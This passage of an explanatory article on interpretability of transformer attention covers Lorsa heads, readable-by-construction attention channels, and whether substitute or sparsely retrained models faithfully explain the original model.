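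To measure superposition, He and colleagues calculated how much each original head in Pythia-160M contributes to each Lorsa head. About half of the Lorsa heads came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. (The main text gives the share spread over several heads as 25%, but the appendix gives about half.) One Lorsa head that predicts "you" by induction drew almost equally on two original heads, both of which perform induction generally.

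On the prompt "36+62=", six Lorsa heads in Llama carry the two numbers to the last position, three for each number. One head for the first number is active when that number is between 27 and 43, another when it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and the third when it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Each head therefore carries partial, overlapping information about the number, similar to the rough sizes and last digits that Claude 3.5 Haiku combines when it adds 36 and 59.

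#### Replacing attention and MLPs together

He et al. also replaced the attention layers of a two-layer transformer with Lorsa and its MLPs with transcoders. The resulting graph showed the induction circuit as a connection between units. But in larger models, their early attempts to find Lorsa heads that feed the queries or keys of other Lorsa heads failed.

Neuronpedia's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B apply the same combination, called Complete Replacement Models, to a full language model. One released layer has about 16,000 Lorsa heads, with 64 active per token.

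### Heads built to be readable

Lorsa reads a head's value vector one direction at a time after training has finished. Oskin (2026), in *Legible-by-Construction*, trains a model from scratch so that each coordinate of the value vector has a meaning of its own. The simplest version passes every coordinate through the logistic function σ, which returns a number between 0 and 1:

v_s = σ(W_V x_s), and head(t) = W_O Σ A(t,s) v_s.

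The unit is one coordinate, or channel, whose value measures the degree to which some property holds at a token. A second version splits the value vector into logical combinations of two sets of such detectors, a and b. It computes a·b ("a and b") and a·(1 − b) ("a and not b"). If a is 0.9 and b is 0.2, these are 0.18 and 0.72.

Oskin leaves the output matrix W_O unrestricted. An earlier attempt forced each head to write along word directions, but the value vectors stopped responding to the text. Oskin thinks this happened because a constant output is enough to reproduce how common each word is, which lowers the loss quickly. The failure also fits Oskin's earlier finding that attention in ordinary models writes away from the directions the unembedding reads.

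Two penalties make the channels easier to read. One pushes values toward 0, and the other, proportional to v(1 − v), pushes them toward either 0 or 1. In an ordinary head, the first penalty would achieve nothing, because the model could divide all values by ten and multiply W_O by ten. The logistic function prevents this because the model can make a value small only by switching the detector off.

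Oskin counts a channel as selective if it varies with the text and lies within 0.1 of either 0 or 1 on more than half of the tokens. In models with 125 million parameters, 44 to 62% of the channels were selective, excluding penalty settings that kept most of the logical detectors off. About half of the selective channels Oskin sampled had a clear meaning, such as abstract nouns ("mind", "love", "idea") or groups of people. Channels with a clear meaning would then make up between a fifth and a third of all channels.

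Oskin reports benchmark results on a par with an ordinary model's, but from only one training run per design. The simplest version did noticeably worse when every head used it. Its best perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, was 146, compared with 109 for the ordinary model. The logical version came closer in some settings, and did better than the ordinary model when only half the heads used it.

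#### "Best" and "worst"

Oskin also combined the logical heads with MLPs built from similar operations. This model continues "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". The largest contributions to this prediction come from MLP units. One promotes superlatives, and another promotes negation words. The strongest head adds 0.77 to the logit for "worst", compared with 2.14 for the strongest MLP unit. One head in layer 9 responds to evaluative words such as "perfect" and "love", and promotes words like "approval" and "rejection" instead of "worst".

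In the sparse GPT-2, by contrast, heads wrote "small" directly to the output. The comparison is loose because the Dickens sentence is famous, and the model may have memorized it rather than computed the opposite. The readable form also doesn't always explain much. For example, the superlative unit computes "a and not b", but both a and b respond to determiners such as "the", and it is unclear why that combination should mean "superlative".

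Attention was less readable in the combined model, where only 30 to 35% of the channels were selective and those in the early layers were mostly constant. The design also leaves the QK circuit unchanged. The multiple-choice questions show that seeing where a head attends can be of little help without knowing why it attends there, although Oskin regards attention patterns as already readable.

### What happens to superposition

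When several attention heads share a function, multi-token transcoders describe it as a mixture of heads, while Lorsa gives it its own head. Oskin's design separates the channels within a head, but the model can still spread one function over channels in several heads.

Sparse post-training reduces the number of heads that a task uses, but it doesn't separate what each head carries. The penalty is based on the number of open connections, and each connection adds the same amount to the penalty whether it carries one number or 64. Training could therefore lower the penalty by packing more functions into fewer connections. The antonym circuit has only five heads, but each could still do more than one thing.

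### Which model the explanation describes

A substitute leaves the original model unchanged but may compute its output differently, as transcoders can for MLPs. When He and colleagues fixed the QK circuits of Lorsa, one such substitute, to those of the original heads, the unexplained variance rose from 11.3% to 12.4%. The best-fitting substitute therefore attends differently from the original model, so its attention patterns may explain the substitute better than they explain the original. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) starts the new heads from the directions that the original heads use, which keeps the two closer at first, but training can still move them apart.

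A small error in a layer's output is also weak evidence that the whole model would behave the same. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures both how well a substitute reproduces a layer and how well the model works with the substitute in place. Transcoders had errors similar to those of simplified MLPs that keep the original neurons, but changed the model's predictions considerably more. Franco and Crovella found that signals with a tiny share of the residual vector's length can control where later heads attend. Squared error gives such signals hardly any weight, so the problem could be worse for attention.

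With sparse post-training, the attention patterns belong to the model that makes the prediction, so this problem doesn't arise for attention, though the MLPs in the antonym graph are still transcoders. But the retrained model may not solve the task as the original did. Draye, Lei and colleagues compared the most important heads in both versions of GPT-2 on two tasks and found that 40 to 50% were the same. How meaningful this overlap is depends on how many heads they compared, since two random sets of 61 out of 144 heads would share about 42%. For single connections, the overlap was 5 to 10%, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly matched heads.

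The researchers don't regard these differences as a failure, because they want the model to reorganize its computation into something simpler. That is reasonable if people then use the sparse model in place of the original and accept a slightly higher loss. For understanding the original GPT-2, the five heads are a hypothesis. Researchers could test it directly by switching off the same heads in the original, or those that carry the same features, and checking whether it still outputs "small".
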